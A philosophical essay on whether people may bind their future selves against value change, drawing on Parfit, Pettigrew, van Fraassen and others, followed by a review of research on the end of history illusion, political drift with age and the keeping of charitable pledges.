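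If anything, the young man's case is easier to make if he and the older man are one person. We usually give a man far more freedom to dispose of property that is or will be his own than to give away a neighbour's estate, even to those who need it more. The young man makes his deed look more like an imposition when he tells his wife to think of the older man as someone else.

Whether the young man may bind his older self depends largely on why the peasants should have the land. If their families cleared and farmed it for generations before his ancestors seized it by force, the land is theirs by right, and the older man can no more complain about losing it than a thief's heir can complain about the return of a stolen painting. If they had no claim at first, but the young man told them of the document and they have since built houses and turned down work elsewhere, revoking it would injure them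 because they relied on him. If the gift was only generous, and the peasants neither have a right to the land nor know about the document, the older man would wrong nobody by keeping the land, so there is no wrong for the young man to prevent.

In the first two versions, the wife has a better answer to her husband than the one Parfit gives her. Her husband can release her from what she owes him, but he can't waive what someone else owes to the peasants. She can accept that he is the man she married, that he is thinking clearly and that her promise to him has lapsed, and still refuse to help him take the land back. Franklin-Hall's condition doesn't rule out her refusal. Under that condition, the young man's will has no authority over a man who no longer shares his values, but the peasants' claim never depended on the young man's will.

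This defence works only if the young man's belief about the peasants is correct. A young landowner who believes in the old order and fears that he will become a socialist could sign a document that keeps the estate in his family for ever. He would be as sincere as Parfit's Russian and might use the same words about his essential ideals. But if the peasants have a right to the land, by signing he helps to commit a wrong that his later self would have corrected.

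### The later self's equal standing

The case against binding starts from the idea that a person is as much an agent at fifty as she was at twenty-five. In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), the legal scholar Bagchi argues that changing one's values is often a sign that one's moral faculties are working. People reason imperfectly and know only part of what bears on their choices, so some of their current values are probably mistaken. Someone who wants to act for the right reasons must therefore keep revising her values. Bagchi calls the capacity to do this persistent agency. A person who has it cannot simply take over the reasons she had years ago. She has to endorse them as she is now, or she is merely carrying out a plan of life that her former self drew up.

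Bagchi argues that a person must act on reasons she can accept at the time she acts. She does not claim that later values are better than earlier ones. She also makes no claim about metaphysical identity and assumes that the woman who made the promise is the woman who must keep it, so she avoids the difficulties that Beck found in Parfit.

Writing exceptions into the commitment would not satisfy Bagchi, because the earlier self still decides what the exceptions are. She gives this answer when she discusses the proposal in the work of another legal philosopher, Dori Kimel. The exceptions must also refer to something outside the person's control. I can promise to collect you from the airport unless I have to work, but if I promise to collect you unless I come to think that you aren't worth the trouble, I have promised nothing. Likewise, the idealist could add a clause to her deed that cancels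 it if the charity's treasurer turns out to be a thief, but a clause that cancels it if her values change would defeat the deed's purpose, which is to hold out against such a change.

Bagchi accepts that people may commit themselves, each striking their own balance between constancy and growth in the promises they make. But she thinks contract law should not enforce a promise merely because someone made it, since the state would then be siding with constancy. She approves of the courts' usual practice of ordering a party who breaks a contract to pay damages rather than perform it. Anthony Kronman, whose 1983 article Matsumura summarises, reaches a similar view by considering someone whose goals have changed through something like a religious conversion. He argues that forcing her to perform services that now seem senseless or repugnant to her would be a kind of self-enslavement, but that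 she may still have to pay for the loss she causes.

By that measure the Russian's document is fairly mild. It takes land from him, but it doesn't make him run a commune, attend meetings or profess socialism. A deed that required him to spend his old age doing these things would be much harder to defend, even if the peasants benefited just as much.

In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, the philosopher Viganò (2023) argues that a person's later self has a right against her earlier self. She adapts this right from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off important options before the child can choose. Viganò thinks a future self is in a similar position, because the present self can shape her life and she can't respond. But this advantage comes only from the direction of time and doesn't give the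 present self greater worth. Both are agents with their own principles to pursue. Each later self therefore has what Viganò calls a right to an open present, and each earlier self has a duty to preserve the conditions any agent would need, such as health, education, income and basic freedoms.

Feinberg himself did not extend the right to adults. He thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence even over her own probable future good. Another objection is that a future self does not exist yet and so has no rights. Viganò answers with the example of someone who injects another person with a virus that will kill him in fifteen years. The injection violates the victim's right to life even though he will not die for years. The example shows that an act can violate a right that lies in the future, but it is weaker as an answer to Feinberg because the victim did not inject himself.

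The right is also less restrictive than its name suggests. Viganò does not ask anyone to keep every option open, since nobody could then make a plan. A young athlete may devote herself to her sport, provided she gets enough education to take up another life if she later wants one. By the same standard, a young idealist could commit a large share of her future wealth as long as she kept enough for her older self to live on.

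### One's own life and what one owes to others

How strong the arguments on each side look depends on what the values are about. Some values concern how one wants to live, such as a preference for art over comfort or for the city over the country, while others concern what one owes to other people, as the Russian's socialism mostly did.

At twenty-five, Clara puts an inheritance into a trust that will pay her an income only while she lives as a poet. She dreads becoming someone who would rather be comfortable, so she asks the trustee, a friend, to promise never to change the terms. At forty-five she wants to train as a vet. She has thought about it for two years, she no longer thinks poetry is the best use of her life, and nobody else has any claim on the money.

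Parfit's argument applies equally to Clara and the Russian. She told her friend that poetry was essential to her, and her psychological connections to the young poet may have weakened as much as his to the young socialist. If his wife may refuse him out of loyalty to his younger self, Clara's friend may refuse her for the same reason. Yet a friend who kept the money from Clara on these grounds would be treating her badly. Since the psychological connections may be the same in both cases, they cannot explain why the wife's refusal seems more reasonable. The most likely explanation is that readers are thinking of the peasants.

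The argument from preventing a wrong does not help the friend, because Clara will wrong nobody by becoming a vet. The argument can apply, however, when a person would gravely harm her own future self. Parfit argues that great imprudence is morally wrong, and that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. His example is a boy who takes up smoking without caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. A girl of fifteen who foresees that at thirty she will sincerely prefer the pleasure of smoking to a long life might bind herself now to protect herself at seventy. This would justify binding oneself against grave and lasting harm, but not against a change of profession like Clara's.

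The arguments for the later self apply fully to Clara. How good her life is for her depends partly on what she values while living it, so the change in her values is itself a reason to let her live differently. If she has the schooling to train as a vet and can earn the fees, the trust might not violate the right to an open present that Viganò describes. But Viganò also holds that a later self may veto an earlier self's plans for her own life once their core principles differ, and the friend should respect that veto.

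These arguments are much weaker in the Russian's case, as both writers allow. Bagchi says that some duties bind us whatever we come to think of them, and that we may not renounce commitments to others if doing so would harm them. Viganò limits the right she defends to decisions that concern oneself, and says that duties to other people can outweigh it. What the Russian owes the peasants does not depend on what he values. If he owes them the land at twenty-five, he still owes it after he has stopped caring about them, unless something besides his feelings has changed.

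His values about other people must still be open to revision, because he can be wrong about what he owes. The older man may have learned that the peasants do not want the land on these terms, he may now have children who depend on him, or he may have found a flaw in his old reasons. His wife should listen to all of this, since it bears on whether the peasants have the claim he once thought they had. But if he can tell her only that he no longer feels as he did, he has given her no reason to revoke the document. Clara, by contrast, needs to tell her friend little more than that her feelings have changed.

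Many actual bindings contain both kinds of value. Bagchi herself doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between them, because the sort of person someone chooses to be affects how she treats others. The idealist's deed might support an opera house she loved at twenty-five and also repay workers her family had cheated. If at fifty she asks her lawyer to cancel the gift to the opera house, he has no good reason to refuse unless the opera company already relies on it. He does have a reason to refuse to cancel the payments to the workers if their claim is sound. If she now denies that her family cheated them, he has to look at the evidence rather than weigh her convictions at twenty-five against those at fifty.

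## Can one tell in advance whether a change of values will be for the better?

When the idealist decides about the deed at twenty-five, she can only examine how a change of mind is likely to come about, and whether she has grounds to trust a change that comes about that way. Her lawyer can't ask what changed her mind until she comes back at fifty.

### Ulysses at the bar and Mark at eleven

Verbeek compares his office worker Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old boy. Mark finds girls disgusting, but he has noticed that slightly older boys become infatuated with them, and he expects that he will too. Like Ulysses, he foresees a change of preference but no loss of reason. Yet Verbeek thinks that Ulysses should decide against the bar in advance, while Mark should make no decision about girls and let things take their course.

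Ulysses will have to choose at the door of the bar, in a hurry and with his friends calling to him, and he may make a mistake. He isn't certain that going in would be wrong, and Verbeek allows that the evening in the bar might turn out better for him. But he has compared the two evenings calmly, and he has some reason to trust that comparison more than the one he will make at the door. Mark has no such reason to trust his present preference over his later one, because what is good for him at eleven may not be good for him at sixteen, and his new preference may be right for him by then.

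The pair suggests that anyone thinking of binding herself should ask whether she has a reason to distrust the process that will produce the change. Her reason has to concern the process itself. If Mark argued that whatever makes boys like girls must be unhealthy because liking girls is disgusting, he would only be using his present values to condemn his later ones, which anyone can do with any change of values.

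Verbeek discusses the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's comparison of an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows the orders because the doctor is better placed to judge, and she has no reason to go on following them once she learns that he isn't. Verbeek thinks decisions can also create other kinds of reasons, but he accepts this account of Ulysses. The decision Ulysses made on the road deserves respect at the door because he was better placed to judge then.

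It is harder to say whether the idealist is better placed to judge at twenty-five or at fifty. At twenty-five she owns very little, so she gains nothing by believing that the rich deserve what they have. At fifty she may have a house, savings and richer friends, and it will suit her to believe it. In this respect she can judge better at twenty-five. But she has never employed anyone or watched a policy she supported fail, and by fifty she will probably know much more about what helps people. She also won't have to decide in a hurry, as Ulysses does. Verbeek says that someone with plenty of time to consider the merits need not decide in advance, and perhaps should not.

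The idealist therefore has to ask of each likely influence whether it would make her more conservative even if conservatism were mistaken. A rising income probably would. The failure of a housing scheme she had campaigned for is different, because she would learn something about such schemes from it. A growing fondness for quiet and routine would be neither a reason for her new values nor a selfish motive for adopting them. She should also ask the same question about her current values. If she took them up at university because all her friends held them, the process that produced them was no more reliable than the one she fears.

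### When to trust a belief one expects to have

Philosophers have worked out a more exact version of this test for beliefs. They measure confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and call a person's degree of confidence in a claim her credence. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, which van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends against its critics. In words, my credence in a claim A, given that my later credence in A will be r, should be r. In symbols:

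P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Here P₀ is my credence now, P₁ is my credence later, and the upright bar means "given that". If I am sure that I will have some definite credence later, it follows that my credence now should be the average of the credences I may have then, each weighted by how likely I think it is. Suppose a patient is waiting for a test result that she thinks is equally likely to leave her 90% sure or 20% sure that she is ill. Today she should be 55% sure.

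Van Fraassen gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and revises the figure overnight. Suppose his methods guarantee that the morning figure will be below 20%, whatever data come in. Then he should have announced a lower figure in the evening.

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which following the principle would be foolish. In one, from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows that she will take the drug tonight should not be 99% sure now that she will be able to fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti for one dinner in ten. Her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 10%, but with the plate in front of her, she should be nearly certain.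 *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) gives the example of someone who will be sure, after ten drinks, that he can drive safely.

The patient can trust her later credence because it will come from a true report that she weighs by standards she already accepts. The drug raises a person's confidence without giving her good evidence, and forgetting takes away evidence that she had. Briggs shows that the principle holds for someone who is certain that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true, and that she will respond to it as she now thinks right. Responding in this way is called conditionalization. If she learns B, her new credence in A will equal her previous credence in A given B.

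Hardly anyone can be certain of either, so Briggs also derives a version for people who expect to go somewhat wrong:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects her later credence to exceed what her evidence will support. Suppose a magician called Persi is about to tell you how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. If he says heads, the chance of heads is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10%. Your later credence will be 100%, which is 5 percentage points too high. You can therefore foresee that you will be too confident and still treat most of that confidence as justified.

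If the idealist expects comfort to distort her judgment at fifty, she has a reason to discount the beliefs she will hold then, but not to dismiss them all. How much she should discount them depends on how much distortion she expects.

Van Fraassen himself does not think that the case of Ulysses refutes the original principle. If the song leaves Ulysses unable to form a considered opinion, then what he shouts from the mast isn't his opinion, and the principle does not apply. If he will still be able to form one, he should commit himself now to changing his mind only for good reasons. Van Fraassen imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist knows that his own diet will have the same deficiency for five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should say that, having been warned, he will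 take care not to change his mind irrationally.

Instead of signing the deed, the idealist could likewise write down what would justify giving up her causes and consult the list whenever she felt her commitment fading. This would leave her free to learn. But the comfort she fears could also change her view of what counts as a good reason, and she would then get the wrong answer even if she applied the list carefully.

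Briggs describes a case in which the standards themselves change. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at a university where all the professors believe that people may choose what to believe, and she is 90% sure that going there would make her believe in God. She should not take this prediction as evidence that God exists. Briggs says that if she sees the university as a trap that would ruin her standards, she should ignore the belief she would acquire there. If she sees it as an education that would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, she should trust that belief. If she sees it as a mixture of the two, she may trust the belief in part. She has to choose among these descriptions before she enrols, using the standards she has now. The idealist has to judge the next twenty-five years of her life in much the same way.

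### From beliefs to values

Van Fraassen also applied the principle to values, with the example of a small boy called Pierino. Today one block is worth three marbles to Pierino, and he knows that in a year one marble will be worth three blocks to him. He sells three marbles for one block, and a year later he buys them back for nine blocks. Each trade seemed fair to him when he made it, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen concludes that a person who wants to avoid such losses should value a thing now within the range of values she thinks she may put on it later.

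This is too strong as a rule about what to care about. Mark is sure that he will like girls, so he would have to start liking them at eleven. If the idealist were sure that she would be a conservative at fifty, she would have to become one at once. Pierino can avoid his loss more easily, by keeping his marbles for the year he will want them. Van Fraassen could answer that a boy who keeps them does not regard the first trade as fair. That seems correct, but it shows only that Pierino should take his later tastes into account when he trades, not that he must already share them. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the principle on arguments about certain loss.

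Spohn (2023) restates the principle so that it covers only empirical claims. This restriction avoids the difficulty of testing a change of values. Stepping off a roof would show someone whether she is right to believe that she can fly, but no such test would show whether someone who comes to care more about comfort than about poetry has changed for the better.

The version Harman (2009) calls Reflection for Desires in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* comes closer to what the idealist needs. According to this principle, if a person reasonably believes that she will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that she will then be in no worse position to know the facts or judge what matters, she should prefer it now. Harman rejects the principle because of cases like that of a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby. If she has the baby, she will love the child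 and reasonably be glad that she did not wait, without being deceived about anything. Yet at fourteen she should still prefer to wait.

According to Harman, beliefs aim at the truth, which is the same now and later, so a later, better-informed belief can serve as expert opinion now. But what a person may reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, and that changes. The mother is glad she had her child at fourteen because she loves that child, but the girl of fourteen doesn't love the child yet. If she waits and has a different child at twenty-five, she will be glad of that too.

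Expected regret can be just as unhelpful. In an example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above the level of the book, so she would regret writing it. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards, which the book would have met, and will regret not writing it. In an article on nudges, ways of steering people's choices without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's related worry that a person may approve of having been nudged only because the nudge changed what she values. For the same reason, the idealist learns little about conservatism from knowing that she will be content with it at fifty. Her present dismay is equally weak evidence against it, since it comes from the values that are in question.

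In Harman's principle, the clause about being in no worse position to judge what matters plays the same role as Briggs's two conditions on beliefs. Briggs can say what makes a change of belief good, namely true evidence and a proper response to it. But explaining what makes someone a better judge of what matters requires a standard of better and worse values that does not simply repeat what the earlier or the later self thinks. If the idealist had such a standard, and could tell which experiences bring people closer to meeting it, she could defer to her later values as the evening forecaster defers to the morning's data. Pettigrew considers the view that there is one true measure of how good outcomes are, and rejects it as implausibly strong.

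People can often judge a change without so complete a standard. If the idealist drops a charity because she finds that it helps nobody, she can use Briggs's conditions to tell when to trust the correction. She may also discover that two of her principles conflict and that one must give way. If she will give up her causes because her friends flatter her for it, she can discount the change without knowing which politics is right. The difficulty remains for brute changes, which are neither corrections nor corruptions.

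### Weighing the values of different times

Pettigrew proposes a way to choose without ranking the two sets of values. One of his examples, Fernando, closely resembles the idealist. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and if he accepts he can never withdraw. He would like to accept, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

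Since the values of more than one time are at stake, Pettigrew suggests that a person should think of himself as a group of selves who have to decide together. He should predict what will happen using the beliefs he has now, but he should judge the outcomes by a weighted average of his past, present and future values, as Pettigrew sets out. If U₁(x), U₂(x) and so on measure how good an outcome x is by the values of each time, its overall value is

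V(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. To give Fernando some invented numbers, suppose that joining the scheme scores 10 by his present values and 2 by his later ones, while staying out scores 4 and 8. If he counts only these two times and weights them equally, both options come to 6. If he gives his present values any more weight than that, he should join.

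One difficulty is that averaging the scores of different selves is meaningful only if they share a common scale. In ordinary decision theory, the numbers represent a person's preferences, and multiplying them all by ten leaves those preferences unchanged. But if only the later Fernando's scores are multiplied by ten, they become 20 and 80, and the equally weighted averages become 15 for joining and 42 for staying out. Staying out is now far ahead, though nothing about Fernando has changed. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to possible ways of finding a common scale.

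The main objection is to the weights, which take up the second half of the book. Pettigrew discusses whether a person may give less weight to selves further away in time, and whether Parfit's view of personal identity would justify doing so. But Fernando has to choose his weights at some age. If at forty he decides that the man of seventy counts for a third, the man of seventy can complain that he had no say. If they choose the weights together, they need further weights to settle how much each one's opinion should count.

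A plain average also ignores how the later values came about. Fernando may come to favour his children because he has grown closer to them, or because a greedy son-in-law has flattered him for ten years. Few people would want to give the later values the same weight in both cases. To weight them differently, Fernando must first decide which kinds of change deserve trust, and averaging doesn't help him decide that. The proposal is still useful for changes he has no reason to trust or distrust, and it gives weight to both his present and his later values.

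### Aspiring to values

Fernando and Mark expect their values to change whether they like it or not. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who set out to acquire values they do not yet have, such as a student who takes a class in order to learn to love a kind of music that now bores her. The student's reason for going cannot be that she loves the music, but she also wants more than a good mark. She has a faint idea that the music is worth loving and hopes to understand why. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, meaning that it anticipates a reason the student will grasp properly only later. On Callard's account, the student is acting rationally, and she treats the music lover she hopes to become as the better judge of what she is doing now.

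One of Pettigrew's characters fits this description. Giang values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care about seriousness a little less. His friend Gail seems to him to have the balance right, and he expects to become more like her if he spends more time with her. Unlike Mark, he can already see, dimly, what is good about the values he will acquire, and after a month with Gail he can ask himself whether he sees it better. He might bind himself in favour of the change by promising to have dinner with her every week.

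The idealist isn't aspiring in this way, because she sees nothing attractive in being a conservative. If she had a conservative aunt whose patience and loyalty she admired, her position would be closer to Giang's, and she would have some reason to leave herself free to change. Callard's account therefore supports the view that a person has less reason to bind herself against a change when she can already see some good in where it leads.

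But she may be mistaken about that good. A trainee at a trading firm might admire how little his colleagues worry about their clients' losses and hope to become as tough as they are. Month by month he might feel that he understands the business better, and end up embarrassed by his early scruples. His progress would feel much like the music student's. Callard could answer that the trainee has not learned to appreciate anything, because indifference to clients is not worth appreciating. That is probably right, but he would need to know it before he started, and he cannot learn it from his sense of seeing more clearly at each stage.

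### A worked example

An invented example can show how much the idealist can settle in advance. Suppose she considers only the case in which her values change. The change will then be a corruption with probability c, a brute change with probability b, or a correction with probability l, where c + b + l = 1.

If she is corrupted, the deed protects her causes and gains G by her earlier values. After a brute change it still gains G by her earlier values, but it costs H by her later ones. If she is corrected, the money would have done more good elsewhere, so the deed costs L by both sets of values. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of her earlier values after a brute change. Her later values then have the weight 1 − w. She should sign if

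cG + b[wG − (1 − w)H] − lL > 0

This rests on several assumptions. G and H must share a common scale, which is also a difficulty for Pettigrew's average. Corrupted values must have no weight, even though the woman who holds them will have to live with less money. The money must also be hers to give or keep, since the sum leaves out the claims of anyone she has cheated. Finally, counting H implies that values she does not yet hold can matter to her decision now. Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* argues that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

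Let G be 100, H be 80 and L be 50. The table gives the result for several sets of probabilities.

| c (corruption) | b (brute change) | l (correction) | w | Sum | Sign the deed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 19 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −2.6 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any | 100 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | any | −50 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −44 | No |

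With the mixed probabilities in the top two rows, the answer changes when w is about 0.24. The value of w makes no difference if she is sure that the change will be a corruption, in which case she should sign, or a correction, in which case she should not. If she is sure of a brute change, she should sign only if w is above H/(G + H), or about 0.44. Raising w by a given amount raises the sum by b(G + H) times that amount, so w matters more when a brute change is more likely.

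Better information can still reverse the answer. In the second row, moving only two percentage points from correction to corruption raises the sum from −2.6 to 0.4. A more carefully written deed would also help. If she adds a clause that cancels the deed when an independent auditor finds that the charity does no good, and this halves L, the sum in the same row rises to 4.9.

Evidence about how other people's values have changed could improve her estimates of c, b and l, and she could ask older friends what such a deed would cost her at fifty. None of this would give her a figure for w. If both selves have equal standing, w is 0.5, and with these numbers she should sign even if she is certain of a brute change. On Franklin-Hall's condition, w is 0 once she no longer holds the earlier values, so she should not sign. Even if she knew exactly how and why her values would change, she would still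 have to choose between these answers.

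## What does research show about how values change?

The idealist's decision about the deed depended partly on how likely her values were to change, and in what direction. Psychologists and political scientists have measured some of this, but they have measured changes in personality and party allegiance more often than changes in values.

### Whether people see a change coming

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a set of studies, with more than 19,000 participants, that compared the change people expect with the change they remember. For one study, the researchers recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a television show. Everyone filled in a short personality questionnaire, and was then randomly assigned to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared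 the predictions of people aged 30, for example, with the memories of people aged 40, since both describe the decade between those ages. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The researchers call this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have just become the person they will be for the rest of their lives.

A similar study asked 2,717 adults how important they found each of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. The gap appeared again, and it was smaller among older people but still present in those over fifty.

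The researchers also asked 170 people how much they would pay for concert tickets. Those asked what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years gave an average of $129. Those asked what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago within the next week gave an average of $80. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay to indulge tastes they will have lost. If they are right, the idealist may promise too much to her causes because she does not foresee how little they will mean to her at fifty. But Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the comparison may be unfair, since people looking back on an old favourite may have heard its bad later albums or already seen it play many times.

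Jarrett's main complaint is that nobody followed the same people over time, so people may have misremembered their past selves rather than mispredicted their future ones. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out with a separate American survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They used a correlation that would be 1 if nobody changed. The correlation was 0.52 between the two tests in that survey, 0.51 between present and remembered personality in their own sample, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. Remembered change therefore matched real change quite well, while predicted change fell short of it. However, the two samples had answered different questionnaires, and the check covered only personality because the researchers had no record of actual change in values.

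The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic objection, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) endorses. Let X be the change in someone's score over ten years. A person who gives her best guess predicts the average of the changes she thinks possible, E(X), so the size of her predicted change is |E(X)|. The people looking back report changes that have already happened, and the average size of these is E|X|. As a matter of arithmetic,

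E|X| ≥ |E(X)|

Suppose a woman is equally likely to become two points more outgoing or two points less. Her best guess is no change, although she is certain to change by two points. A population of such people would show the "illusion" without anyone making a mistake. The same can happen with preferences. Quoidbach and colleagues asked 7,130 people whether their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby and their best friend had changed or would change. If each of the five has a 40% chance of changing, the best answer for each is "the same", yet on average two will change.

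This objection applies less to one of the 2013 studies, in which 1,163 people rated either how much they had changed as a person in the last ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. Someone who knows that she will change, but not how, can still say so, yet people expected less change than others remembered. But the study again relied on memory, and its question was not specifically about values.

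Later studies followed the same people over time. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three rounds of an American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their future rating. About 38% predicted the right amount of change, 26% too much and 36% too little. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed the survey and reached the opposite conclusion, because ratings changed on average by more than people had predicted. A reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), reported that ratings changed by an average of 0.97 points, compared with a predicted 0.82. It also found that people in their thirties, forties and fifties typically expected too much improvement.

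These results are compatible because a minority who are badly wrong can move an average. Ellenberg's inequality also applies to the comparison of averages, so a difference of 0.15 points is weak evidence of an illusion. A person can also become more satisfied with her life without caring about different things.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) is the closest test of the idealist's case, because it followed people's values as well as their personalities. The researchers surveyed 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice over four months. Participants rated themselves, predicted their next ratings, and later tried to recall their first ones. Across all the measures, they underestimated the size of the coming change by 0.72 standard deviations, a large error,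 and the size of their past change by 0.51.

Part of this error is probably noise. People answer the same questionnaire slightly differently the second time even if they haven't changed, and the method counts those differences as real change. The overall pattern appeared on every measure except a ten-item personality questionnaire. Answers to that questionnaire were much steadier over two weeks than answers to the five-item one.

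The finding about direction is harder to attribute to noise, which raises scores as often as it lowers them. On most measures, about as many students got worse as got better, but few had predicted getting worse. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a gain of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale but lost about 12. For values, "better" has an odd meaning. The researchers counted an increase in a value's importance as an improvement because a separate panel of 100 people said they would be pleased by such an increase in themselves.

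If people mostly overlook changes in their values that they would dislike, few of those with reason to bind themselves will think of doing so. The idealist is unusual in expecting a change that dismays her, but she may still be wrong. Even if she correctly predicts the direction of the change, she may misjudge its size.

The gap between remembered and expected change may also have causes other than an illusion. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports four studies in which British participants expected less change than they remembered, including in their basic values, while Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years and expected to stay the same over the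 next ten. Most people's traits develop roughly this way, so the participants may simply have known the usual pattern.

*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, compares public beliefs about how much personality changes with eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. A representative sample of 887 Americans thought that personality changes less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list that included health, income and self-esteem. In the surveys, personality traits changed about as much as most of the other things measured, and often more. But the Americans were judging the average person rather than forecasting their own lives, and the surveys measured few things that could be called values. One was the importance of religion, and its average shifted less than that of anything else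 the researchers tracked. Quoidbach and colleagues compare such cases to the lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies while each one goes up and down all day, so individuals could have changed a great deal even though the average did not.

### Whether idealists become conservative

At the British general election of 1997, 23% of twenty-year-olds and 42% of eighty-year-olds voted Conservative, according to British Election Study figures reported in PsyPost. People may have changed their views as they aged, or the older generation may have voted the same way all their lives. Following one generation for decades rules out differences between generations, but any change could still come from events its members lived through rather than from ageing.

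An American study that began in 1965 comes close to the idealist's case. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, researchers surveyed high-school students and their parents that year and again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when 935 people remained. The former students were then about fifty, the age at which the idealist expects to want her money back. The political scientists Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing analysed the participants' party, how they described their own politics and their views on selected issues. They compared the answers with national averages from the same years to allow for the events of the period.

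Political attitudes in the study stayed remarkably stable, so a young woman in this group would probably have kept her politics. People who did move were more likely to move from left to right than from right to left. However, the study covers the families of one American school generation, and people who dropped out of the study over its 32 years may have changed more than those who stayed.

The economist Sam Peltzman found a stronger drift. Chicago Booth's *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* presents his analysis of American surveys from 1974 to 2018, in which he scored self-described liberals as −1, moderates as 0 and conservatives as +1. Because the surveys interviewed new people each time, he grouped people by year of birth and tracked the groups rather than individuals. By Chicago Booth's account, people start out disproportionately liberal, become more conservative than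 liberal at about 45, and by retirement lean as far to the right as they once did to the left.

Peltzman's scores are based on what people call themselves, and a woman can come to call herself conservative without changing any of her opinions if the country moves left around her. There is some evidence that labels can change while opinions stay the same. An article in Generations, a journal on ageing, reports that recent long-term studies find a fair number of people changing party, particularly from Democratic to Republican, while their political opinions rarely change. Danigelis (2007) set out to separate changes within a generation from the replacement of one generation by the next. The researchers found that on race and on civil liberties for communists, older people had even become more liberal, and had moved further in that direction than younger people. Danigelis told Live Science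 that, at least on race, the older group had further to go because it had started from much more negative feelings.

Whether the idealist later wants to cancel the deed depends more on her opinions than on her political label. If she votes for a conservative party at fifty but still wants her money to feed the hungry, she won't ask her lawyer to cancel it. The saying that people lose their ideals with age is therefore a weaker reason for her to sign than it first seems.

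### How many people keep a pledge to give

Records of charitable pledges show behaviour more directly, because they track what people do with their money. Giving What We Can, an organisation that developed alongside the effective altruism movement, invites people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities for life. Nobody enforces the pledge. Five years after making it, only about 30% of pledgers still record donations on the organisation's platform.

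That figure doesn't mean that 70% have stopped giving, because some people donate directly to charities and never enter it on the website. One member wrote that he had kept the pledge for ten years while hardly reporting anything. Earlier figures looked much better. In 2014 the organisation counted 1.7% of members leaving each year and another 4.7% falling silent, meaning they had not answered roughly annual messages for two years.

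Over a long period, the estimate depends heavily on how one counts the silent members. At constant yearly rates, if every silent member were still giving, 92% of pledgers would be keeping the pledge after five years and 65% after twenty-five. If every silent member had stopped, the figures would be 72% and 19%. The idealist wants to know about the twenty-fifth year, where the two estimates are far apart, and the rates may also change as people get older. The newer figure of 30% suggests that the loss may be faster than either calculation implies, unless many people keep giving without recording it.

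Among those who do record donations, the average amount has risen over time. This may be because their commitment or incomes have grown, or because less committed people have stopped recording donations.

The records also don't show why people stop. One former pledger may have lost her job. Another may still believe in the pledge but keep putting off the payment, so her problem is closer to the smoker's than to the idealist's. A third may have decided that her money does more good spent on training for useful work. Only some of those who stop have changed their values, and some of these people may have had good reasons for the change.

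### How onlookers judge a change

Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to feel that Scrooge discovers who he really was when he turns from a miser into a generous man. Few would say the same about a generous man who turned into a miser. Psychologists have studied this tendency by asking people which parts of someone belong to his "true self", meaning who he is deep down.

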